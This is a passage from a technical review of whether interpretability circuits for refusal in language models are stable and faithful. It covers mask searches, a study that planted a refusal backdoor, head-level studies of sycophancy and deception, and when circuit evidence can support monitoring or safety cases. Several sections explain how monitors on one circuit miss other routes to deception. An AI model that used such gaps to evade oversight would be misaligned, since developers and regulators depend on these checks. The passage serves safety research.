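The starting point produces part of this high overlap. Suppose the A-or-B model keeps both of its routes at every checkpoint. Independent searches that choose at random would return A or B equally often, for an average overlap of 0.5. A search that starts with A on and B off already has a working circuit, so it would keep A every time, for an overlap of 1, even though the model is just as redundant.

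The circuit from before safety training overlapped by about 0.60 with those found several checkpoints later, more than twice the overlap between independent searches on one unchanged model. In these experiments, starting a search from an earlier circuit affected the overlap more than using the same model did. Measuring how much of the drift comes from safety training would require repeatedly restarting the search from its own result on an unchanged model, to see how much drift the search itself produces.

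### A circuit that always refuses

Each circuit refused every prompt in a set of new harmful prompts, but the intact models refused only 48% (Llama), 35% (Qwen) and 16% (Mistral) of them. The circuits therefore fail the first part of faithfulness. The sample was also small, since the appendix describes a test with 50 prompts, and a perfect score on 50 is compatible with a true refusal rate as low as 94%.

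The mismatch isn't surprising, because the search rewards refusals that the intact model would not have given. The circuits also have to work with more than 99% of the MLP neurons set to zero, and Haider and colleagues warn that this may lead a search to build a new solution.

A more serious gap is that Yu and colleagues did not test the circuits alone on harmless prompts. Imagine a circuit that ignores the prompt and always produces the same refusal:

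| | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Intact Llama | 48% | 0.8% |
| Llama circuit alone | 100% | not tested |
| Fixed refusal | 100% | 100% |

A circuit that gives a fixed refusal to every prompt would score perfectly on the published test. The search wouldn't rule it out, since every training prompt calls for a refusal. The sparsity penalty might even favour it, because a circuit that doesn't need to recognise harm can probably be smaller. The intact model evidently does distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that distinction is most of what a refusal circuit should explain.

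With the selected neurons disabled, the three models never refused, but the training loss was designed to produce this result. The effect carried over to new prompts, so the selected neurons matter for refusal in some way. Disabling the same number of random neurons also made two of the three models refuse less, though the drop was smaller, so general disruption may explain part of the effect.

### An earlier study with two masks

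In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had already learned masks on two safety-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. One of their experiments included the missing comparison between prompts that should produce a refusal and prompts that should not. They first planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Here the behaviour was refusal. They then searched for its circuit using prompts with and without the trigger. The circuit alone gave the planted refusal on all prompts with the trigger and almost none without it. The mask was trained to produce this difference, but a circuit that refused every prompt would still have failed the test.

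Their test of ordinary safety behaviour is weaker because it counts harmful answers, not refusals. The intact Llama gave harmful answers to 0.8% of harmful prompts, and the circuit alone to 0.0%, but a broken model that produces nonsense would also score 0.0%. The researchers saw this problem in another experiment. Removing the straight-through trick from the backdoor search gave a perfect score but destroyed the model's mathematical ability, and they attributed the score to the model's collapse.

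*SafeSeek* also trains separate masks to find sufficient and necessary parts. In Llama, the sufficient circuit, which worked alone, had 0.32% of the attention heads and 1.38% of the neurons. The necessary circuit, whose removal mattered, had 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons. The different sizes show that these can't be the same circuit, although the paper uses one name for both. The main text doesn't report how much the results of repeated searches overlap for either circuit.

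### Safety training confined to the circuit

Yu and colleagues also trained the models to refuse harmful requests while updating only the neurons in the refusal circuits, hoping to improve safety without damaging other abilities. For comparison, they trained random sets of neurons of the same size, a control like the shuffled masks in pruning research, and also trained the whole model in the usual way.

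They used two kinds of training, imitation of written refusals and direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In each cell of this table, the first number is the percentage of harmful prompts that received a harmful answer, and the second is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Model and training | Before | Circuit only | Random neurons | Whole model |
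|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, written refusals | 50.3 / 0.8 | 5.7 / 1.6 | 18.9 / 2.8 | 17.0 / 18.8 |
| Llama, answer pairs | 50.3 / 0.8 | 0.6 / 3.2 | 6.9 / 3.6 | 17.0 / 2.8 |
| Qwen, written refusals | 34.0 / 5.2 | 6.9 / 6.8 | 20.8 / 5.6 | 0.6 / 28.4 |
| Qwen, answer pairs | 34.0 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 17.6 | 0.0 / 8.0 | 0.0 / 34.8 |
| Mistral, written refusals | 39.6 / 0.8 | 2.5 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 5.2 | 0.6 / 7.6 |
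| Mistral, answer pairs | 39.6 / 0.8 | 7.5 / 5.6 | 37.7 / 2.0 | 16.4 / 4.8 |

The circuit beat random neurons on harmful prompts in five of the six comparisons. The exception was Qwen with answer pairs, where random neurons did just as well and caused less than half as many refusals of harmless prompts. Random neurons also preserved general ability as well as the circuit did, with higher scores on a mathematics test in four of the six comparisons. Changing only a few neurons seems to protect general ability whichever neurons they are, so the circuit's main advantage is a stronger effect on harmful prompts.

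Results for SN-Tune, an attribution method, show why the second number in each cell matters. Yu and colleagues used it to select neurons in Llama, then trained those neurons on written refusals. The resulting model gave no harmful answers but refused 86% of harmless prompts.

They repeated the comparison between the circuit and random neurons with four training seeds, apparently only for written refusals. The average rate of harmful answers was 5.5% with the circuit and 20.3% with random neurons in Llama, 11.3% and 19.8% in Qwen, and 5.4% and 12.6% in Mistral. The confidence intervals for all three gaps exclude zero, but they were calculated by resampling prompts, so they mostly reflect the choice of prompts. Measured against the variation between seeds, the gap is about 4.3 standard errors in Llama, 2.6 in Qwen and just under 2 in Mistral. With only four runs on each side, the Mistral result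 could easily be luck. The Llama result has further support, since the worst run with the circuit did better than the best of 18 runs with random neurons.

This is evidence that the search selects useful neurons, at least in Llama, but much weaker evidence that the intact model used those neurons to refuse. The search favours neurons that make written refusals more likely, so training them is naturally a good way to teach a model to produce written refusals. The search and this kind of training also used the same dataset. The training with answer pairs used a different one, and the circuit's advantage there in Llama and Mistral suggests that it is useful beyond one collection of refusals.

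For Qwen and Mistral, the trained circuits have 3,594 and 5,724 neurons, while the circuits that refused every harmful prompt have 9,972 and 7,677. The four seeds also did not vary the circuit. A next experiment could take two circuits from independent searches, with an overlap of about 0.26, and confine training to each in turn. This would test whether the benefit depends on having found one particular circuit, and so whether the choice of search seed matters in practice.

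### Safety regions from ten datasets

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether a safety region stays the same when the dataset changes. A safety region is a set of weights, neurons or layers supposedly responsible for a model's safety behaviour. They tested four published methods, one of them in two versions (SNIP and Wanda). Three of the methods rank parts of the model by importance and the fourth, SafeLayer, searches for a range of layers, so none of them learns a mask.

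Each method found ten safety regions, one from the original dataset of harmful prompts and one from each of nine new datasets of the same size. The joint overlap of all ten regions was then measured. Each method was also applied to harmless prompts to find a region for general ability. This region was removed from every safety region, and the overlap was measured again.

| Method | What it selects | Overlap of ten regions | After removing the region for general ability |
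|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | adapter weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges cover three or four models per method and, for SNIP and Wanda, several region sizes. Unlike the other methods, NLSR first trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on safety data. Its regions come from different trained weights, so its value of 0.01 for one Mistral model is weak evidence of how stable a region would be in a fixed model.

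How much of the agreement between safety regions comes from general ability? For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the overlap was 0.58 before the removal and 0.19 after it. Suppose the ten regions together contain 100 neurons, of which all ten share 58. If the removal takes x of the shared neurons and y of the others, then

(58 − x) / (100 − x − y) = 0.19.

The smallest possible x is about 48, when y is zero. So at least 83% of the neurons common to all ten safety regions also belong to the region for general ability. The same calculation for SNIP on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with each region limited to the top 1% of weights, gives a minimum of 39%.

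SafeNeuron's high figure may be due to its selection rule, which keeps a neuron only if it is among the most important for every harmful prompt in the dataset. Neurons that matter for 200 different prompts are likely to matter for reading almost any text. Li and colleagues also point out that reading a prompt is part of refusing it, because a model has to understand a request before it can recognise harm. The overlap between safety and general ability suggests that the most repeatable part of a safety region is often the part least specific to safety, but it doesn't show that a model lacks a refusal mechanism.

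*SafeSeek* concludes nearly the opposite, that safety circuits are structurally separate from general ability. With its safety circuit switched off, Llama kept 92% of its score on a broad test of knowledge. But the training loss in that study penalises overlap between the safety circuit and the rest of the model, so the method partly imposes this separation. An 8% drop is also not negligible for such a small set of parts. Both findings can be true if refusal depends on some fairly specialised neurons and many general-purpose ones.

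### What changes with the dataset

How stable the safety region looked depended on the order in which Li and colleagues added datasets. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3, when they started with the original dataset and then added the nine new ones, the overlap after removing general ability seemed to level off, with the last dataset lowering it by only 3.3%. When they added the original dataset last, it lowered the overlap by 23.7%. The nine new datasets came from a single collection and covered nearly the same subjects, so agreement among them was weak evidence of a general safety region.

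Li and colleagues then limited each dataset to a single kind of harm, such as cybercrime or drugs. SNIP and Wanda regions overlapped more when the kinds of harm were more alike, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. For SafeNeuron the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. The SNIP and Wanda tests compared only ten pairs, drawn from five kinds of harm, so chance could have strongly affected their correlations.

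An attempt to reproduce SafeLayer succeeded only in part. The method's first step, which finds the middle layers where a model's internal activity begins to differ between harmful and harmless prompts, gave consistent results across ten datasets. The second step, which is meant to find exactly where the safety layers end, gave several candidate endpoints for some models, and these changed with the dataset. The broad location of safety behaviour may therefore be stable even where its precise boundary is not.

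Li and colleagues leave open whether the regions are unstable because current methods are poor or because no fixed region exists, and their experiments can't distinguish the two. They also don't measure how a learned mask would change across the same ten datasets, and nobody seems to have tested this for refusal.

### Why NeST looks more stable

Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues report much higher stability in *NeST* (2026). They record how strongly each MLP neuron responds to harmful and harmless prompts, then train a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each neuron a weight, to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. They keep the neurons with unusually large positive weights. Across ten models, the neurons selected with two different harmful datasets overlapped by 90.2% on average.

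Comparing two sets at a time instead of ten explains part, but not all, of the gap between this figure and those of Li and colleagues. Suppose ten regions share a fixed core, and every other neuron has an even chance of appearing in each region. If the joint overlap is 0.58, as for SafeNeuron on Llama-3, two of the regions overlap by about 0.77. Under the same assumptions, a pairwise overlap of 0.90 corresponds to a joint overlap of about 0.81, which is still above 0.58.

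Much of the rest may come from the harmless prompts, a collection of reasoning questions that Behrouzi and colleagues did not change. A probe can separate such questions from requests for harmful help by subject or style, without detecting harm. Neurons that respond to this difference would appear with either harmful dataset. A harder test would change both the harmful and the harmless prompts, and would use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

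Changing only the seed gave a lower average overlap of 76.8%, ranging from 63.3% in Qwen2.5-7B to 90.5% in the smallest Llama model. The researchers presumably kept the seed fixed when comparing datasets, because changing both would probably give less overlap than changing the seed alone. They attribute the variation between seeds to redundant neurons and neurons near the cut-off. This is plausible, because a probe can divide its weight in many ways among neurons with similar information.

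Even perfect agreement would show only that the same neurons predict whether a prompt is harmful, because the probe does not test whether the model uses them to refuse. *NeST* shows that training these neurons makes models safer. But its main comparisons do not include a random set of neurons of the same size, so they can't show how much of the improvement depends on which neurons are trained.

### Bias, sycophancy and deception

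*Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021), an early learned-mask study of gender bias, repeated its search ten times. It looked for individual units that could change whether an LSTM, a type of language model that preceded transformers, chose "he" or "she". The ten runs found seven different units in total. Two appeared in every run, and the others appeared in 10% to 60% of runs.

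The joint overlap of the ten sets is 2/7, or 0.29. An average run found 3.6 units, and two runs shared about 2.6 of them, so the average pair overlapped by roughly 0.57. When the task was choosing singular or plural verbs, four of six units appeared in every run. Small sets like these have a recognisable core, but the search looked for units whose values could change the answer, which is easier than finding a circuit that can produce the answer alone.

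Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, used a related mask on the attention heads of GPT-2 small. The model tends to continue their prompts, such as "The nurse said that", with a stereotyped pronoun. They compared the mask's top ten heads with the top ten from ACDC and from a method that swaps the output of one head at a time. Five heads appeared in all three lists, whereas randomly chosen lists would share almost none. Four of the mask's heads appeared in neither of the other lists, perhaps because only the mask was also trained to leave the rest of the model's output unchanged.

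Chintam and colleagues then trained only the selected heads on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. On one bias test, training the selected heads improved the model's score by 4.8%, while training random heads made it slightly worse. On another, random heads gave the larger average improvement, 1.9% compared with 0.9% for the selected heads. The five seeds behind these averages varied only the training, so the study doesn't measure whether a second mask search would choose the same heads.

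No learned-mask study of sycophancy or deception appears to report repeated searches. Research on these behaviours mostly ranks attention heads by their effect. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) swaps the outputs of single heads between runs, then takes the ten heads with the largest effect in the earlier layers and the ten in the later layers. The earlier heads carry the user's opinion and the later ones retrieve the answer. The researchers chose the size of each group by setting a fixed limit of ten.

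*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found that sycophancy and lying involve overlapping heads in twelve models. In the largest models, the shared heads are "causally sufficient without being uniquely necessary". Other parts of those models can evidently have the same effect, so repeating a search for these heads might find different ones even if the search worked perfectly.

*The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of deception, has a stricter design than most of the refusal studies. The researchers picked the smallest group of top-ranked heads that at least halved the probability of a deceptive sentence in one environment. They then tested the same group, unchanged, in four other environments, with controls that included random heads from the same layers. A refusal circuit could be tested the same way, with new kinds of harmful request in place of the new environments and harmless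 requests added to each.

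## What a safety claim needs from a circuit

The same circuit can support some safety claims and not others. One successful experiment can show that a set of neurons is able to produce refusals. It takes much more evidence to show that a developer needs to monitor only those neurons. The table uses refusal as the example.

| Claim | What it requires | A test that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit can produce refusals | sufficiency | run it alone on new harmful and harmless prompts |
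| The model stops refusing without it | necessity | remove it from the intact model, and compare with removing random parts |
| This is how the model refuses | both parts of faithfulness | compare circuit and model prompt by prompt, then swap activations in both |
| The model has no other way to refuse | uniqueness | search for other circuits, with a penalty for reusing parts |
| Monitoring or freezing these parts is enough | coverage of every route | let an adversary try to change the behaviour without touching these parts |

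The first two claims require neither uniqueness nor stability. If one search returns a circuit that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, that circuit can produce refusals even if nineteen other searches all return different circuits.

The third claim requires faithfulness. It doesn't strictly require stability, but if the search is unstable, an account based on one run may leave out other routes. The fourth claim requires uniqueness, which experiments on a large model can refute but not prove. Finding a second working circuit would disprove it, but a search that finds none may simply have been too weak.

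The fifth claim doesn't require a unique circuit, because a developer could monitor several. But together those circuits must cover every route to the behaviour, including routes the model uses only on unusual prompts. If a model can produce a harmful behaviour such as deception through either route A or route B, a monitor on A misses all the deception that goes through B. For a protective behaviour such as refusal, the monitor instead raises a false alarm when A fails, because the model can still refuse through B.

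Freezing a circuit's weights is even harder to justify. Later training could change earlier layers so that the frozen neurons no longer receive any signal that a request is harmful, or it could strengthen later components that override them. Either could happen even if the circuit is unique and faithful in today's model. Confining safety training to a circuit, as Yu and colleagues did, requires much less of the circuit, because researchers can measure the trained model's behaviour directly.

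*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between claims about which activations predict refusal, whether changing activations causes it, and what a change would have done on one particular prompt. An experiment that changes activations can show that the change affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found the only mechanism or that the result extends to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

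In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. As they acknowledge, this figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", so it is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

Even a successful intervention can mislead researchers about how a model works. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) shows this with a three-number example, which can be simplified to two. Suppose p records whether a prompt is harmful, but no later component uses it. Suppose also that q is always 0 in normal runs, but would trigger a refusal if it rose. The pair (p, q) is (1, 0) on a harmful prompt and (−1, 0) on a harmless one. If a researcher copies the harmful prompt's value along the direction (1, 1) into the harmless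 run, this adds (1, 1), so the pair becomes (0, 1) and the model refuses. The intervention caused the refusal through q, which the model never used in normal runs. A mask that sets most of a network to zero can also create values that never occur in normal runs.

### Circuits in safety documents

Circuit evidence has started to appear in safety documents, though not from learned masks. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a public assessment of the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says it experimented with attribution graphs as part of its alignment assessment. These are the graphs of learned features that Parekh's method prunes. Such a graph doesn't have to be unique or even very stable if researchers use it to find leads that they then check in other ways.

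*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives this kind of evidence a larger role. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper describes mechanistic evidence as strong support for explanations of why behaviour is safe, if it meets criteria such as independence, coverage and reproducibility. Whether a circuit is reproducible depends on the claim. The refusal circuits with an average overlap of 26% would not meet the reproducibility criterion if a developer presented one as the list of neurons responsible for refusal. They might meet it if the developer claimed only that a small circuit can produce refusals, since each search found one.

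The European Union's AI Act could create a more formal use for circuits. For high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit decisions, Annex IV requires documentation of "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. A provider could use a circuit to help meet these duties, but a description of the system's design and training might be enough. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For stand-alone systems, they now apply from 2 December 2027.

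### Would two analysts file the same statement?

Mahale tested what would happen if providers based their documentation on circuits. Two competent analysts might study the same model with the same software but choose different settings. If their circuits lead to contradictory statements, a regulator can't rely on either.

The study used GPT-2 small and the IOI task. It varied seven choices: the score that ranks edges, the type of ablation, the source of the replacement values, the measure of success, the threshold, the prompt wording and the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run. Every run with one of the seven ranking scores crashed, which left 15,840 combinations of settings, called specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

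A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate it (early, middle or late) and how many components it involves (sparse, moderate or distributed). The most common statement was "early layers, distributed", at 41.1%. The next was "late layers, sparse", at 28.5%. If n of the N circuits give a particular statement, the probability that two circuits chosen at random give different ones is

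1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1),

where the sum runs over all the statements. Mahale calls this the flip rate.

| Which pairs, and which statement | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|
| All pairs, full statement | 73.2% |
| Same measure of success, full statement | 59.4% |
| All pairs, layers only | 57.3% |
| Same circuit size, layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size, layers only | 38.2% |

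The circuits had a median overlap of only 4%. Still, the last two rows show that circuits of equal size share layers more often than random selections do, so they contain some information about the model.

Much of the 73.2% reflects differences in circuit size. At least 2,692 of the 3,107 "early layers, distributed" statements came from circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, up to nearly a third of the model. A statement about such a circuit can differ from one about a 10-edge circuit because the two describe the model at different levels of detail.

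The 27.1% is a fairer figure, but it averages two different groups. All the circuits with at least 5,000 edges led to the same statement. Among smaller circuits, pairs of equal size led to statements naming different layers about 45% of the time. Most of those pairs consist of 10-edge circuits, which make up a third of the sample. Accuracy in the study ranged from 51% for small circuits to 95% for large ones, where guessing would give 50%. So many of the disagreements are between circuits that can't do the task, and a careful analyst would not file either of them.

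Such circuits could enter the sample because the four measures of success test different claims. One of them, comprehensiveness, measures how much damage removing a circuit causes, so it tests necessity. A circuit passed this measure in 3,947 of 3,960 specifications, but passed the sufficiency measure in only 877. Because one tests necessity and the other sufficiency, two analysts who use these measures may get different circuits without either being wrong. This may be why fixing the measure reduced the flip rate more than fixing any other single choice.

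Other limits make it hard to generalise from the result. It comes from one author, one small model and one task, and the threshold rule discarded 52.3% of the specifications that ran. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M but has not yet run it. All the circuits came from attribution methods, and the seed changed only which prompts the search used. A comparable study of learned masks would vary the starting values, noise, sparsity penalty and training target, and its flip rate could be higher or lower.

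### A rule for filing evidence

Mahale also proposes a rule for deciding when circuit evidence is consistent enough to file. The analyst lists all the defensible settings, with a published source for each, and fixes the program that turns circuits into statements. The evidence is acceptable at tolerance α if

share of specifications that give the most common statement ≥ 1 − α.

With a tolerance of 20%, a statement passes only if at least 80% of the specifications agree on it. The IOI statement failed with 41.1% agreement. A much coarser statement, meant for a person affected by a decision and with only two possible versions, also failed, with 72.9%.

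The rule is practical because a regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct. But it measures only agreement, so a method that makes the same mistake under every setting would pass. An analyst could also pass by making the statement vague or the list of settings short. Requiring published sources for the settings doesn't prevent vague statements, and it only partly prevents short lists, since the analyst can still leave some settings out.

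The rule can also reject a true claim. In the A-or-B model, if a search returns each part half the time, only 50% of runs support the claim "A carries the answer". But A can carry the answer, and one well-tested run is enough to show it. The rule suits claims about the mechanism better than claims about what a circuit can do.

### Keeping what the runs share

When runs disagree, keeping only the parts that every run returns can leave nothing. In the A-or-B model, if each run returns A or B with equal probability, five runs have only a 1 in 16 chance of all returning the same part. Otherwise, their intersection is empty and their union contains both routes.

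The right way to summarise several runs depends on the claim. To show that a circuit can produce a behaviour, a researcher should report a single run that works, because an intersection or union of several runs is a new circuit that needs its own test. The union is a better starting point for deciding what to monitor, though it can include many irrelevant parts. Across twenty seeds, the union of Chen and colleagues' IOI circuits contained 6,560 edges, a fifth of those in GPT-2 small. The intersection suits a claim about parts that every known route needs, such as component C in the three-switch example.

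CIRCUS, Parekh's method for attribution graphs, prunes one graph with several pairs of thresholds. The edges that survive every time form the intersection, which Parekh calls the core. Other edges that survive at least half the time are "contingent", and the rest are "noise". In the version presented at ICML 2026, Parekh reports that the core is 28 times smaller than the union but retains 86% of the graph's influence.

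This influence is a sum of edge weights, and the thresholds remove edges with little influence, so the core should score well almost by construction. A test on the models themselves gives better evidence that the core contains parts that matter. Parekh copied the activations of the core's nodes from one prompt into another and measured how far the output moved towards the first prompt's answer. It moved 57% as far as it did when all the union's nodes were copied, compared with 20% for the same number of random nodes.

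Changing thresholds on a single graph tests only one source of instability. Applying the same three labels to masks learned from different seeds could hide real mechanisms. Suppose a model has three equally good routes and each search finds one at random. Each route would appear in about a third of the runs, and the method would label all three routes as noise.

Some uses avoid this problem because they don't depend on the circuit being a correct explanation. A warning signal, for example, only has to predict which outputs need checking. Parekh uses the share of influence retained to flag low-confidence outputs for a person to check. This method caught 90% of the cases it should have, and 78% of its flags were correct.

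### What certification guarantees

*Certified Circuits* goes further and offers a mathematical guarantee about changes to the data. It runs an attribution search on 1,000 random subsets of a dataset and, in the image experiments, keeps a component only if it wins more than 95% of the votes. Each subset includes any given image with a probability of 40%. Changing one image can therefore affect only about 40% of the runs, so a component with 95% of the votes must keep at least 55%, which is still a majority. More generally, the number of changes that the guarantee covers is

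log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down,

where τ is the required share of votes and p is the probability of deleting each example. This gives one change for the image experiments and 59 for one of the GPT-2 tasks. For that task, p was 0.99 and the dataset had 100 prompts, so a typical run saw only about one prompt.

The paper states that the certified circuit will not change, but the proof shows only that the majority vote on each certified component will not flip. A component whose share of the vote falls from 95% to 55% keeps its majority but no longer passes the 95% cut-off, so a new circuit would leave it out. In practice the circuits were still very stable, with an average overlap of 0.973 over 40 seeds.

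The certified circuits were highly stable but not faithful to the model. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool standard image classifiers, the full model classified 7% of images correctly and the circuits classified 94% correctly. *Certified Circuits* interprets this as evidence that the circuits capture the intended concept better, but such a large difference in accuracy means that they do not reproduce the model's behavior on these images.

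The test also made high scores easy to get, because the researchers ran each class's circuit only on images of that class. A crocodile circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100%, just as a circuit that refused every prompt would score 100% on harmful prompts.

Repeating a search can remove random variation but not a bias that every run shares. Suppose a shortcut needs 8 edges, the model's real mechanism needs 12, and both give the right answer on all the training prompts. A sparsity penalty favours the shortcut in every run, so twenty good searches would all return the same 8 edges. The circuits would have an overlap of 1, but none of them would be the mechanism the model uses.

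### Reporting variation across datasets

Researchers can also leave the search unchanged and report how much its results vary. Méloux and colleagues recommend running the search on at least 100 resampled datasets, then reporting the average overlap between the circuits and how much the circuits' rate of disagreement with the model varies. They tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Their own resampled circuits fell short of this, with an average overlap of 0.56.

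A fixed minimum for average overlap is convenient but hard to interpret, because a low average may come from redundancy in the model and a high one from a search that always starts from the same point. With learned masks, resampling the prompts doesn't capture variation from starting values and noise, so measuring that variation requires separate runs. Researchers should publish the individual overlaps as well as the average.

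### A reporting protocol, with an invented example

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing interpretability claims on held-out prompts, against null baselines such as shuffled weights, and with interventions. It also warns against treating any checklist as proof of quality. The following protocol applies these ideas to learned masks. In the invented example, a developer wants to show that a chat model refuses requests for weapons instructions through one circuit, and that it can't refuse them without that circuit. The model has 100,000 neurons that the mask can switch off.

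1. **Fix the claim and the settings first.** Record what the switches control, the ablation, the training target, the penalty and the rule for rounding. Report every run, including failures. Here the target is the intact model's own output, on both harmful and harmless prompts.

2. **Repeat the search, changing one thing at a time.** Twenty resampled datasets with the same seed give circuits of 500 neurons with an average overlap of 0.76. Twenty new seeds with the same data give two groups. Twelve runs return versions of circuit P and eight return versions of circuit Q. Overlap is about 0.8 within each group and 0.1 between them, compared with 0.0025 by chance. Resampling the data alone would have missed Q. The developer should also repeat the search at several penalties.

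3. **Look for alternatives.** A search with a penalty for reusing P and Q finds a third circuit, R, which overlaps P by only 0.03.

4. **Run each circuit alone on new prompts.** The developer uses 500 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones that resemble them, and freezes the normalisation scales so that small circuits don't look stronger than they are.

| | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Same decision as the model |
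|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90% | 4% | – |
| P | 91% | 5% | 96% |
| Q | 92% | 30% | 84% |
| R | 88% | 6% | 93% |

Circuit Q is stable but unfaithful, and it may be reacting to alarming words regardless of the request. Circuit P matches the model well. They agree on more than the 87% of prompts that would be expected if they made decisions independently at the same rates.

5. **Remove the circuits from the intact model.** Without P, the model still refuses 62% of harmful prompts, and without R, 71%. Without both, it refuses 8%. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers leaves the rate at 87%. The model's scores on ordinary tasks barely change when P and R are missing, so general damage doesn't explain the drop.

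6. **Test the mechanism.** The developer swaps activations between harmful and harmless prompts 200 times, in the circuit and in the full model. P responds as the model does in 120 cases, while P and R running together do so in 184.

7. **File the strongest claim that passed.** The original claim failed at step 5, because the model often refuses without P. The developer can instead file this statement: "On the prompts we tested, the model refuses weapons requests mainly through two largely separate circuits, P and R. Each can refuse such requests by itself, and removing both nearly stops refusals. We have not ruled out other routes." A monitor for the loss of refusal should therefore cover both P and R, and the developer should repeat these tests whenever the model receives further training.
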